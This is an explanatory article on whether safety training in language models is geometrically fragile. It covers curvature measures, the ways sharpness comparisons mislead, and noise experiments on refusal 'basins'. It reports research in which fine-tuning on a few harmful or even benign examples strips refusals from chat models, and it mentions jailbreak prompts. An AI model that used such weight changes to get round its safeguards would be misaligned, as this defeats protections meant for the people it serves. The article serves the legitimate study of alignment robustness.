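# Whether safety training settles in sharper regions of weight space than capabilities

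## What would it mean for safety training to settle in a sharp region?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers. A small open model has a few billion weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions. Developers set these weights in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and it gains most of its capabilities (language, knowledge, mathematics, coding). During safety training, developers train the model further, on example answers or on ratings of its own answers, until it refuses requests for things like malware or help with a fraud. This is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller and more specific dataset.

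A small amount of later fine-tuning can undo those refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then sent each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo fully complied with 1.8% of the instructions before training on ten harmful examples and 88.8% afterward. Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 50% after only five gradient steps, which are small adjustments of the weights. Harmless data also weakened refusals, though less. One pass over Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo (the starting figure differs because the system prompt did) and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

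General ability held up better. On MT-Bench, a broad benchmark scored from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples. It fell further, to 6.68, after training on the benign Alpaca dataset, so benign training also reduced general ability. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap between safety and capability losses, starting from safety-trained models that refused almost every harmful request. After training on 100 benign examples, the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, reached 85.7% in the worst case. In a parallel test, accuracy on science questions fell by about 10%.

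An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the requests and on the grader. The Alpaca-tuned Llama had an ASR of 16.1% on Qi and colleagues' own instructions but 5.2% on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, with a keyword search as the grader. The asymmetry between safety and capabilities is large enough to hold despite this kind of variation, and it needs an explanation.

One proposed geometric explanation is that safety training leaves the model at a point in weight space where refusal depends on a few directions and drops steeply along them, while capabilities depend on a broader, flatter region. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that alignment (roughly, the trained-in tendency to behave as developers intend) concentrates in "low-dimensional subspaces with sharp curvature". *AsFT* (2025) describes a "narrow safety basin", in which a model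 stays safe when its weights move far along the direction that safety training took, but only when they move a short way along a harmful one.

### One point, many landscapes

A model with n weights corresponds to a point in an n-dimensional space, called its weight space. Changing one weight moves the point along one axis, and retraining usually moves it along all of them. A loss assigns a number to every point. For language models, this number is typically the negative log probability of the desired answers, so lower is better. If we picture the loss as height, weight space becomes a landscape, and training moves the model downhill.

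Each behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or solving mathematics problems, has its own loss landscape over the same weights. The finished model is a single point in weight space, so safety and capabilities settle in the same place. The hypothesis is that the refusal loss rises quickly as the weights move away from that point (it is sharp there), while the capability loss rises slowly (it is flat).

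Sharpness is a property of the particular weights, so two models that compute exactly the same thing can differ in it. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, analyse a small network that multiplies its input by one weight, w₁, and then by another, w₂. If the right answer is to return the input unchanged, any pair with w₁w₂ = 1 is perfect, so the best solutions form a curve rather than a single point. Both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are on this curve. For inputs of typical size 1, adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the average squared error from 0 to 0.01 at the first point and to 1 at the second. The steepest curvature, which their formula gives here as 2(1/w₁² + 1/w₂²), is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1).

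Training can "settle" in a sharp or flat part of such a valley, and where it comes to rest depends partly on the optimizer. Gradient descent, the standard downhill procedure, cannot stay at a minimum whose steepest curvature exceeds 2 divided by its step size, so larger steps prevent it from settling in the narrow stretches. Rescaling the weights in the example changed the sharpness but not the behaviour, so comparisons of sharpness can mislead.

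### The loss near a solution

Write θ* for the weights at the end of training and Δθ for a small change to them. A Taylor expansion of the loss L gives

L(θ* + Δθ) ≈ L(θ*) + gᵀΔθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

Here g is the gradient, the list of slopes along each weight, and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which shows how the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. At the bottom of a valley every slope is zero, so the g term drops out and the loss change is ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ. With a single weight, this is half the curvature times the square of the distance. A step of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by 0.5 where the curvature is 100 and by 0.005 where it is 1.

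The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 billion billion entries, which is too many to write out. Researchers instead move the weights slightly forward and slightly backward along a chosen direction, compute the gradient at both points, and divide the difference by the distance between them. This gives the product of the Hessian with that direction, and with enough of these products they can estimate the overall distribution of curvature. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) applied the method to open models with up to 100 billion weights.

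Research on safety more often uses the Fisher information matrix, F. Take an answer y that the model itself gives to a prompt x, with probability π(y|x), and compute the gradient of the log of that probability. F is the average, over prompts and answers, of this gradient multiplied by its own transpose:

F = E[∇log π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x)ᵀ]

For a direction v of length 1, vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher matrix, is the average squared rate at which the log probabilities of the model's answers change as the weights move along v. If it is zero, a small move along v doesn't change the outputs. F also measures curvature. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) explains that F is exactly the Hessian of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

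The idea that F marks the weights a behaviour relies on has also been used outside safety research. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) wanted a network to learn a second task without losing the first. They penalised each weight's squared distance from its old value, scaled by that weight's entry on the diagonal of F. They chose the Fisher matrix because it matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, can be computed from first derivatives alone, and is always positive semi-definite. On a series of scrambled-digit tasks, penalising all weights equally preserved much of the old skill but left the network too little freedom to learn the new one. The Fisher-weighted penalty allowed both, so in small networks, at least, F does pick out weights that matter to a task.

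Springer and colleagues carry the same approximation over to safety. They score a behaviour by the average log probability of its reference answers, and show that a small change to the weights lowers this score by

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

plus terms of third order in the size of the change. The derivation assumes that the model's answers already match the reference distribution exactly. That removes the slope term and turns the loss into a KL divergence. They call the assumption idealized, and extend their main results to weaker local conditions. Real safety training stops somewhere short of a perfect optimum, so some slope remains, and a long fine-tuning run may carry the weights well outside the region where a quadratic formula is any good. The local picture is most trustworthy for small changes.

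### Worst direction, average direction, number of directions

F and H are both symmetric, which means that weight space has n mutually perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors, along which the quadratic formula falls apart into separate terms. The curvature along each eigenvector is its eigenvalue, λᵢ. If a weight change has a component cᵢ along the i-th eigenvector, the loss rises by

½ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λₙcₙ²)

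The top eigenvalue, λmax, is the largest curvature in any direction. A step of length r can raise the loss by at most ½ λmax r², and it reaches that maximum when it points along the top eigenvector.

The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and it determines the average rise in loss over random directions. For a random step of length r, the squared component along each eigenvector, cᵢ², averages r²/n, so the loss rises on average by r²/(2n) times the trace. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) connects two common meanings of "sharpness" to the top eigenvalue and the trace. The top eigenvalue corresponds to the largest rise in loss within a small radius, and the trace corresponds to the average rise over random directions at that radius. A solution can be sharp by one measure and flat by the other, which causes much of the confusion around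 the safety hypothesis.

Dividing the trace by the top eigenvalue gives the effective rank, a rough count of the directions with substantial curvature. It equals k if k directions share the same curvature and the rest have none, and it is close to 1 if one direction has much more curvature than all the others combined.

Low effective rank also occurs outside safety training. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, describes a persistent pattern in trained networks, where most eigenvalues are near zero and a few are isolated outliers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) uses this pattern to explain how its method can fine-tune models of up to 66 billion weights using only loss values at randomly perturbed weights. Classical theory predicts that such a method would be slower than ordinary training by a factor of about the number of weights,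 but the paper proposes that the slowdown depends on the effective rank instead. It infers the low rank from earlier work, because measuring it directly in a large model would have taken too much computation. Since ordinary tasks such as sentiment classification seem to have low effective rank too, finding a handful of dominant directions for refusal is little evidence for the hypothesis, which requires refusal to have fewer of them than capabilities have.

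### Ten steep directions against ten thousand gentle ones

Suppose a hypothetical model has a million weights. Its refusals depend on 10 directions, each with curvature 100, and one of its capabilities depends on 10,000 directions, each with curvature 1. All other directions are perfectly flat for both.

| | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive directions | 10 | 10,000 |
| Top eigenvalue | 100 | 1 |
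| Trace | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Effective rank | 10 | 10,000 |
| Loss rise, worst step of length 1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Average loss rise, random step of length 1 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

A step in the worst direction for each behaviour hurts safety 100 times more than the capability. A random step of the same length hurts the capability 10 times more than safety. Choosing the worst direction instead of a random one increases the damage to safety by a factor of 100,000, but increases the damage to the capability by a factor of only 100.

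In practice, random noise affects every weight. If each weight receives an independent error with standard deviation σ, the average rise in the loss is ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, which comes to 500σ² for safety and 5,000σ² for the capability. These figures don't depend on the total number of weights, and the rise is still ten times larger for the capability.

Under random noise, higher curvature makes safety more fragile, while having fewer sensitive directions makes it less so. Safety's curvature is a hundred times higher here, but it has a thousand times fewer sensitive directions, so its trace is ten times smaller. With 100 sensitive directions instead of 10, the traces would be equal, and with more than 100, noise would affect safety more. A model that is both much sharper and much lower-dimensional in its refusals should be vulnerable to targeted weight changes but fairly robust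 to random ones. If an experiment finds that random noise destroys refusals first, the likely explanations are that safety has the larger trace, or that refusals flip after a smaller rise in loss than correct answers do.

The second reading matters because an ASR counts each answer as either a success or a failure. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, plotted benchmark scores as they moved a model's weights along random directions. Scores stayed almost constant over some distance and then collapsed, a shape they call a basin. When they scored likelihoods instead, the surface was smooth. A refusal can evidently become less and less probable before the model stops refusing, and the quadratic formula describes only this gradual decline.

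Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging weight change of the same length. Along that direction, every ability they tested collapsed abruptly, capabilities as well as safety. Fine-tuning falls between random and worst-case changes, because its updates are fitted to a dataset rather than drawn at random or chosen to do the most harm. The share of an update that lies in the sensitive directions therefore has to be measured, and it will differ between datasets.

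### Four claims that can come apart

The hypothesis bundles together four claims:

1. Safety is sharper. At the trained weights, the refusal loss has higher curvature than the losses for capabilities.
2. Safety depends on fewer directions in weight space than capabilities do.
3. This geometry is the reason that safety is fragile.
4. Making the region around the model flatter would make safety last longer.

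The first two are measurements, and their results can conflict. Guo and colleagues found that curvature is concentrated in fewer directions for refusal than for science questions, and that safety training lowered the top eigenvalues for refusal roughly 100-fold across most layers. By those measurements, safety is low-dimensional, but the training made it flatter.

The third claim is causal, and the worked example shows that it needs a mechanism. A random update in a million-dimensional space puts on average only one part in 100,000 of its squared length into any fixed set of 10 directions. If benign fine-tuning behaved like a random update, it would barely move the weights within a small sensitive subspace, and safety training would be well protected. Springer and colleagues make this point and argue that something must steer the weights into the subspace. They propose the curvature of the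 fine-tuning loss. Unless some such mechanism exists, claims 1 and 2 could both be true and still not explain the Alpaca result. Qi and colleagues suspected that current safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. If they are right, the training method could instead produce both the fragility and the unusual curvature, with neither causing the other.

The fourth claim is about a remedy, and it is independent of the others. Flattening a behaviour may make it last longer even if it was no sharper than its neighbours to begin with. This is the hope behind sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that lowers the loss at the worst nearby point. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that larger basins would protect a model against both benign and harmful fine-tuning. But even if sharpness is the true cause of fragility, flattening could disappoint, because enough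 fine-tuning can move the weights out of any flattened region. The benefit also depends on which measure of sharpness the remedy lowers. Suppose an optimizer took the 10 safety directions of curvature 100 and spread the same total over 100 directions of curvature 10. The worst aimed step would do a tenth of the damage, but the trace would still be 1,000, so random noise would do as much damage as before.

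## How can the sharpness of two behaviours be compared fairly?

To show that refusals are sharper than mathematics, a researcher has to measure and compare the curvature of each. Either curvature can change a hundredfold without changing the model's answers, so a difference between them may have little to do with how durable each behaviour is.

### Rescaling the weights

The two-weight network in the previous section had equally good solutions with curvatures of 4 and 200. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proved that a common class of deep networks also has equally good solutions with different curvatures. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α therefore multiplies its output by α. If a network has weights θ₁ before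 the ReLU and θ₂ after it, multiplying all of θ₁ by α and dividing all of θ₂ by α leaves every output unchanged.

The curvature does change. When θ₁ is ten times larger, a step of fixed length changes it proportionally ten times less, so the loss rises more slowly along that step. In the Hessian, the block for θ₁ shrinks by a factor of α² and the block for θ₂ grows by α². At any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero, some choice of α therefore makes the top eigenvalue and the trace arbitrarily large. An older definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low. This definition also fails, because in these networks that volume is infinite at every minimum, so all minima count as equally flat.

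Any rescaling affects safety and capabilities together, but it can affect them unequally. Suppose refusal has a curvature of 1 in the first layer and 10 in the second, while mathematics has 10 in the first and 1 in the second, with no interaction between layers. Both have a top eigenvalue of 10. Multiplying the first layer by √10 and dividing the second by √10 leaves the model's answers unchanged, but refusal now has curvatures of 0.1 and 100 while mathematics has 1 and 10, so refusal looks ten times sharper. The reverse rescaling also preserves the answers, but makes mathematics look ten times sharper.

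Comparing the behaviours one layer at a time avoids this, because rescaling a layer multiplies both behaviours' curvatures in that layer by the same factor. In the example, refusal is ten times flatter in the first layer and ten times sharper in the second for any α. This only partly solves the problem, because a ReLU network also allows each hidden unit to have its own α.

How much this matters in practice is disputed. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, points out that the same rescaling distorts the gradient just as badly, yet gradient descent finds good solutions because nobody rescales a network halfway through training. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) adds that rescaling two layers can sharpen a flat minimum but cannot flatten every sharp one. If two weights in the same layer have very different curvatures,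 rescaling does not change the ratio between them. Raw curvature is also useful for predicting the effect of adding noise of a fixed size to the stored weights, since the sharper of two equivalent networks does degrade more. But the measurement applies to that particular set of weights, and another set with the same behaviour could give a different result.

### Measuring relative to the size of the weights

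The usual way to make the comparison fair is to scale each weight change in proportion to the size of the weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) show why in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. They trained a nine-layer image classifier twice, once with small batches (few examples per update) and once with large ones, and plotted the loss along the straight line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch solution looked sharp. When they added weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the small-batch solution looked sharp and the large-batch solution looked wide, although the small-batch solution did better on new images both times. Weight decay had changed the sizes of the weights, which hardly matter in that network because a later step rescales each layer's output.

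Li and colleagues therefore draw a random direction and rescale each part of it to the length of the matching group of weights in the model. In their version, a group is one filter, the weights that feed a single unit, while a coarser version matches whole layers. With filter matching, the two solutions differed much less, and the sharper-looking one now had the higher test error. With layer matching, sharpness tracked test error less closely. Neither version fully fixes the problem. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports networks whose layer outputs still explode along filter-matched directions, because the matching limits the size of a weight change but not its effect.

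Plotting the loss along a line between two solutions can also hide a difference in sharpness. Mulayoff and Michaeli show that in the two-weight network, the loss along the line from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is symmetric, so the two ends look equally sharp.

Adaptive sharpness builds proportional weight changes into the measure itself. Each weight wᵢ receives random noise with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|, where ρ sets the overall noise level. For small ρ, the average rise in loss is

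½ρ² (H₁₁w₁² + H₂₂w₂² + … + Hₙₙwₙ²)

where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along weight i alone. In the two-weight network, the sum in brackets is 4 at (1, 1) and also 4 at (10, 0.1), so the artificial difference is gone. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, prove that the measure ignores any rescaling of individual weights that leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and they explain why this covers the main rescalings in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

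They then tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts generalization (performance on new data), and mostly it didn't. Among 56 image transformers with error rates from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative, and under one version of the measure the flattest models tended to make the most errors. For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, error rates on one set of unusual test questions ranged from 45% to 95%, but their correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04. In a controlled experiment with small image classifiers, sharpness was correlated with the learning rate (the step size of training), whether or not this helped predict accuracy.

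Sharpness measures how much a small weight change raises the loss, so it could predict damage from noise even if it fails to predict test error. The link between sharpness and the learning rate is more worrying here, because pretraining and safety training use different settings, which could themselves produce a difference in sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues also compare only models measured on the same data, because new data means a new loss surface. A comparison of refusals with mathematics can't follow that rule, since the two behaviours are measured on different data.

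Later papers disagree about whether a better measure would restore the link with generalization. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) attribute the lost link to the attention layers of transformers, which allow many more changes that leave the output alone than simple rescaling does. They find a strong correlation once their definition of sharpness excludes these changes. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) also reports a strong correlation, using a measure based on the entropy of the Hessian. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues that flatness has no intrinsic meaning until the directions that leave the function unchanged are removed, and *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) derives generalization bounds from a definition of that kind.

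Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) conclude in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that researchers can't interpret sharpness across tasks without accounting for how complex the learned function is. Correcting for rescaling would not solve this problem. In simple two-class problems, tightening the boundary between the classes made the solutions sharper, even when the network classified everything correctly. In image classifiers, standard techniques against overfitting often led to solutions that were both sharper and more accurate. Refusal may need a fine boundary, since "how do I kill a Python process" and "how do I kill a person" share most of their words. If so, high curvature for refusals could reflect the task rather than any weakness in the safety training.

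### Yes/no scores turn slopes into steps

Most safety experiments count answers instead of measuring a loss. Whether an answer counts as correct depends on its margin, which is how much higher the model scores it than the alternative. For refusals, Guo and colleagues compute the margin at the first position of the answer. They take the highest raw score (logit) among a set of refusal words and subtract the highest among a set of compliance words, so a positive margin means that refusal scored higher.

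Suppose 100 refusals all have a margin of 5, and 100 correct exam answers have margins spread evenly from 0 to 10, so both groups average 5. Suppose also that a weight change lowers every margin by the same amount.

| Drop in every margin | Refusals that survive | Exam answers that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 60% |
| 6 | 0% | 40% |
| 8 | 0% | 20% |

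The weight change moves both behaviours equally, so neither is more sensitive. Testing only at a drop of 4 would make refusals look sturdier, while testing only at 6 would make them look far more fragile. Real refusals may well resemble the first group, because they use a few stock phrases and developers train them on similar requests, while exam questions range from easy ones to ones the model barely knows. A sudden collapse of refusals is therefore weak evidence of high curvature. The average margin, which Guo and colleagues report, wouldn't distinguish the two groups here, but the spread of margins would.

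Chen and colleagues argue that the basins in their plots of benchmark scores are more than an effect of thresholds. Their evidence is that, inside a basin, the model's sentences often change while its final answer stays correct. This is inconclusive, because wording can change wherever two phrasings were almost equally probable, even if the final answer is still much more probable than the alternatives.

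Starting scores also distort the comparison. A model that refuses everything can only get worse, but a model that scores 60% on an exam has wrong answers that noise may correct by chance. If noise breaks ten correct answers out of 100 and corrects six wrong ones, accuracy falls by 4 points, whereas ten broken refusals out of 100 lower the refusal rate by 10 points. Guessing on a four-option exam scores 25%, so a model that starts at 70% has only 45 points to lose, and a 10-point drop takes it 22% of the way to guessing. Chen and colleagues therefore put each benchmark on a common scale between its own lowest and highest values.

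The floor for safety, the score a badly damaged model gets, depends on the grader. If the model writes nonsense, a keyword search finds no refusal and counts a successful attack, while a grader that checks for usable harmful content does not.

### Confidence can look like flatness

Measuring losses instead of counting answers removes the steps but leaves another problem. Consider a single decision to refuse or comply, with refusal probability p. The model computes a margin z, and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When z rises slightly, the log probability of refusing rises at rate 1−p, and the log probability of complying falls at rate p. The Fisher value is the average of the squared rates over the model's own answers:

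p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p)

The empirical Fisher uses a fixed target answer instead of the model's own. If the target is always refusal, only the first rate is used, and the value is (1−p)². Multiplying either value by s² gives the curvature in weight space, where s is the rate at which the margin changes as the weights move. Comparing fragility requires s, but the Fisher value depends on both s and p.

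| Refusal probability p | Margin z | Fisher, p(1−p) | Empirical Fisher, (1−p)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.99 and s stays the same, the Fisher value falls about 25-fold and the empirical Fisher falls 2,500-fold. Part of this drop reflects real protection, because a confident refusal has a larger margin to lose, but the curvature exaggerates that protection. Between p = 0.9 and p = 0.99, the margin roughly doubles, while the Fisher value falls ninefold and the empirical Fisher a hundredfold. The curvature also doesn't stay low as the weights move. Starting from p = 0.99, the quadratic formula predicts that lowering the margin by 4.6 raises the refusal loss by 0.15, but the true rise is 0.68.

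Guo and colleagues found that safety training lowered the top refusal eigenvalues about 100-fold, but they used an empirical Fisher with refusals as the fixed targets. In the one-decision model, raising p from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the empirical Fisher value 100-fold but the true Fisher value only about fivefold. A real refusal is a sequence of many word choices, so these numbers won't carry over exactly, but rising confidence could explain much of the apparent flattening.

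*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* argues that, in general, the empirical Fisher approaches the true one at a minimum if the model can reproduce the real frequencies of the answers and has seen enough data for its size. Large networks instead tend to fit their training answers almost perfectly, so the gradient on each answer nearly vanishes, and so does the empirical Fisher, while the Hessian generally doesn't. The paper recommends sampling one answer per prompt from the model and using the gradient on that answer, which gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher matrix with the same amount of computation. Sampling removes the 2,500-fold distortion but not the 25-fold one, which is present in the true Fisher matrix.

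The effect shows up in real measurements. Granziol trained logistic regression to recognise handwritten digits. This model has only one layer, so scale can't be shifted between layers. A stronger penalty on large weights raised validation accuracy from 93.48% to 94.08%, but also raised the top eigenvalue from 12.26 to 15.84. Granziol attributes this to large weights pushing the loss toward zero, with the curvature shrinking as the loss does. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) found that when sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is used in language modelling, its pressure toward flatness acts almost entirely through the model's output scores. They call this route spurious because a model can lower its sharpness just by becoming overconfident, even in wrong answers.

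Differences in confidence can also make one behaviour look sharper than another in the same model. With more than two options, the corresponding factor is the sum of ŷ(1−ŷ) over the options, where ŷ is the probability of each. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives it for image classifiers. A refusal at 99% gives about 0.02, while a four-option exam question with 70% on the right answer and 10% on each of the others gives 0.48. The exam question would look 24 times sharper even if weight changes moved the underlying scores equally, so low measured sharpness can hide fragility in confident refusals.

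One correction is to divide the output scores by their own spread, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. Andriushchenko and colleagues do this in half of their measurements. A second correction is to report the margin, z, separately from its slope along the steepest direction, s. The ratio z/s estimates how far the weights must move before the answer flips, which is closer to what people mean by "fragile".

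### A capability taught at the same stage

Even with a perfect measure of sharpness, the result would depend on which capability is compared with refusals. If refusals fail before general knowledge does as the weights change, the reason could be that the model learned refusals later, or from far fewer examples. A fair test needs a capability that developers also taught by fine-tuning, with a similar number of examples and similar accuracy before the weights change.

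Guo and colleagues include a control of this kind. They fine-tuned the same baseline model on science questions, then gave it the same benign training as the safety-trained model. Both behaviours were therefore learned at the same stage, but a pretrained model probably knows much of the science already, so the fine-tuning may have taught it less. Refusals of harmless requests would be a closer match. Developers could teach a model to decline questions about cooking, using as many examples as they use for harmful requests, and then damage the weights. If both kinds of refusal disappeared after the same amount of damage, the fragility would be a property of refusals taught by fine-tuning, whatever their subject.

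When reading an experiment that compares safety with a capability, it helps to check:

1. Did both behaviours undergo the same weight change, and was its size fixed or proportional to the weights?
2. Does the score measure probabilities or count answers? If it counts answers, did the researchers try several sizes of weight change and allow for guessing?
3. How confident was the model in each behaviour before the change?
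4. Does a Fisher estimate use answers sampled from the model or fixed targets?
5. At what stage did the model learn the capability, from how much data, and how accurate was it at the start?

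## What does random noise in the weights do to refusals and to capabilities?

Random noise is the simplest kind of damage to a model's weights because it doesn't target a particular behaviour. Noise experiments can miss a few steep directions in weight space, but they show whether refusals fail before capabilities when every weight changes slightly.

### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" for a pattern they saw in four open chat models (Llama-2-7b-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B). They drew a random direction in weight space and scaled its part in each layer to the length of that layer's weights. Then they moved the model along this direction by a fraction α, so that at α = 0.1 the change in each layer was 10% as long as the layer's weights. At each of about 20 steps from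 α = −0.5 to α = 0.5, they gave the model the first 80 AdvBench requests and counted the refusals with a keyword search.

Near the original weights, the ASR stayed as low as it was without noise. Farther out, refusals disappeared almost at once. All four models had such a basin, but its width and depth differed. Llama-2-13b-Chat had a wider one than the 7-billion-weight version. The shape remained when Peng and colleagues replaced the keyword search with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. It also remained with a second set of requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use.

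Peng and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7b-Chat on three subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Unlike safety, the scores changed gradually, with no flat region or sudden drop, so the researchers concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. One model and one random direction are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The score in US foreign policy was even slightly higher at α = 0.15 than at the original weights, but that subject has only 100 questions, so a few answers changing by chance could explain it.

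Refusals collapsed while Llama 2's text was still fluent, which it remained up to about α = 0.4 in either direction. At α = −0.25, the model correctly added up a startup's spending over two years but also began a tutorial on creating computer viruses. At α = +0.25, it refused the virus request but failed to do the sum. At ±0.5, it wrote gibberish in reply to both.

These sample answers are only anecdotes, but they seem to conflict with the quadratic approximation. Under that approximation, equal steps in opposite directions from a minimum raise the loss by the same amount. If a step in one direction removes refusals and an equal step in the opposite direction doesn't, then either the model isn't at a minimum of its refusal loss or the steps are too large for the approximation to hold.

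Noise can also make a model safer. Peng and colleagues tried six jailbreaks, prompts that attackers had designed to get past Llama 2's refusals. Four worked on the original model, but some slightly noisy copies resisted more of the six than the original did. Noise can apparently disrupt a jailbreak fitted to one exact set of weights more easily than it disrupts the refusal that the jailbreak defeats.

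### A score for the basin

Peng and colleagues summarized the basin as a single number, VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation). They subtracted the ASR from its maximum of 100 and averaged the result over α between −0.5 and 0.5 along three random directions, so a higher score is safer. Llama 3 scored 90.40 (using Llama 2's system prompt, because it has none of its own), Llama 2 scored 85.32, and Mistral scored 82.04. The paper gives Vicuna's score as 73.26 in one table and 77.37 in another.

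The formula leaves out points where the ASR has reached 100, so VISAGE measures the depth of a basin much better than its width. Suppose one model refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond, and another does the same with a cutoff of α = 0.4. Both score 100, but they would score 20 and 80 if the average included every point. The score also depends on the prompt. An earlier version of Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 74.11 with its system prompt and 20.78 without it.

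Peng and colleagues propose VISAGE to predict how much safety a model will lose in fine-tuning. They tested it on Llama 2 and Vicuna, using harmful examples.

| | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE | 85.32 | 73.26 |
| ASR before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| ASR after 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| ASR after 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| ASR after 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher VISAGE score stayed slightly safer after fine-tuning, but both models lost nearly all their refusals. With only two models, a random guess would get the order right half the time, and the attack success rate (ASR) before fine-tuning gives the same order as VISAGE.

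They also plotted the path of Llama 2's weights during harmful fine-tuning. The model left the basin when trained on 100 harmful examples but stayed inside when 100 safe examples were mixed in. The plot is a plane through the original model and the two fine-tuned ones, so the unsafe model was bound to appear in an unsafe region. The plot doesn't explain why training took it there.

### Capabilities have basins too

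Chen and colleagues tested more capabilities and got a different result. In chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, they measured general knowledge with MMLU, mathematics with GSM8K (school word problems), coding with HumanEval (short programming tasks) and safety with AdvBench. They added noise with the same standard deviation to every weight, regardless of the size of the weights in its layer. All four abilities had basins in all three models.

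In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the general-knowledge basin, and the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the general-knowledge basin. So refusals withstood more random noise than coding did in two of the three models, which counts against the idea that refusals generally fail first.

The raw scores for Qwen2.5-7B show what a basin looks like in numbers. Safety stayed at exactly 100% up to a noise level of 0.001, while mathematics stayed at 84% and general knowledge at 76% up to 0.0015. Coding declined slowly and then collapsed:

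| Noise level | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 0% |

Safety has a slightly narrower basin than mathematics if the basin is strictly defined as the region where the score doesn't change, but this could be because safety started with a perfect score.

The coding score fell fastest between noise levels of 0.0045 and 0.0055, dropping from 54% to 11%. The noise grew by 22% over that range, which in the quadratic formula makes the average rise in loss about 49% larger. A moderate increase in loss can therefore produce a sharp drop in a score that only counts successes.

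Basins also grow with model size. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights barely had one, while the 32-billion-weight version had basins nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion one. In three models that handle images as well as text, reading text in a picture had the widest basin. Safety, answering questions about charts, and solving expert-level problems all had narrower ones. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because developers add both safety and advanced reasoning late in training, on top of more basic abilities. If so, a narrow basin reflects how late the model learned a skill and isn't specific to refusals.

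### How much do random directions differ?

Chen and colleagues report that different random directions gave nearly identical curves. This similarity is evidence about how many directions a behaviour depends on. If k directions have the same curvature and the rest have none, the quadratic rise in loss varies between random directions by about √(2/k) of its average. This variation is 45% for k = 10 and 1.4% for k = 10,000. If refusals depended on only ten directions, the width of the safety basin should vary visibly between random directions.

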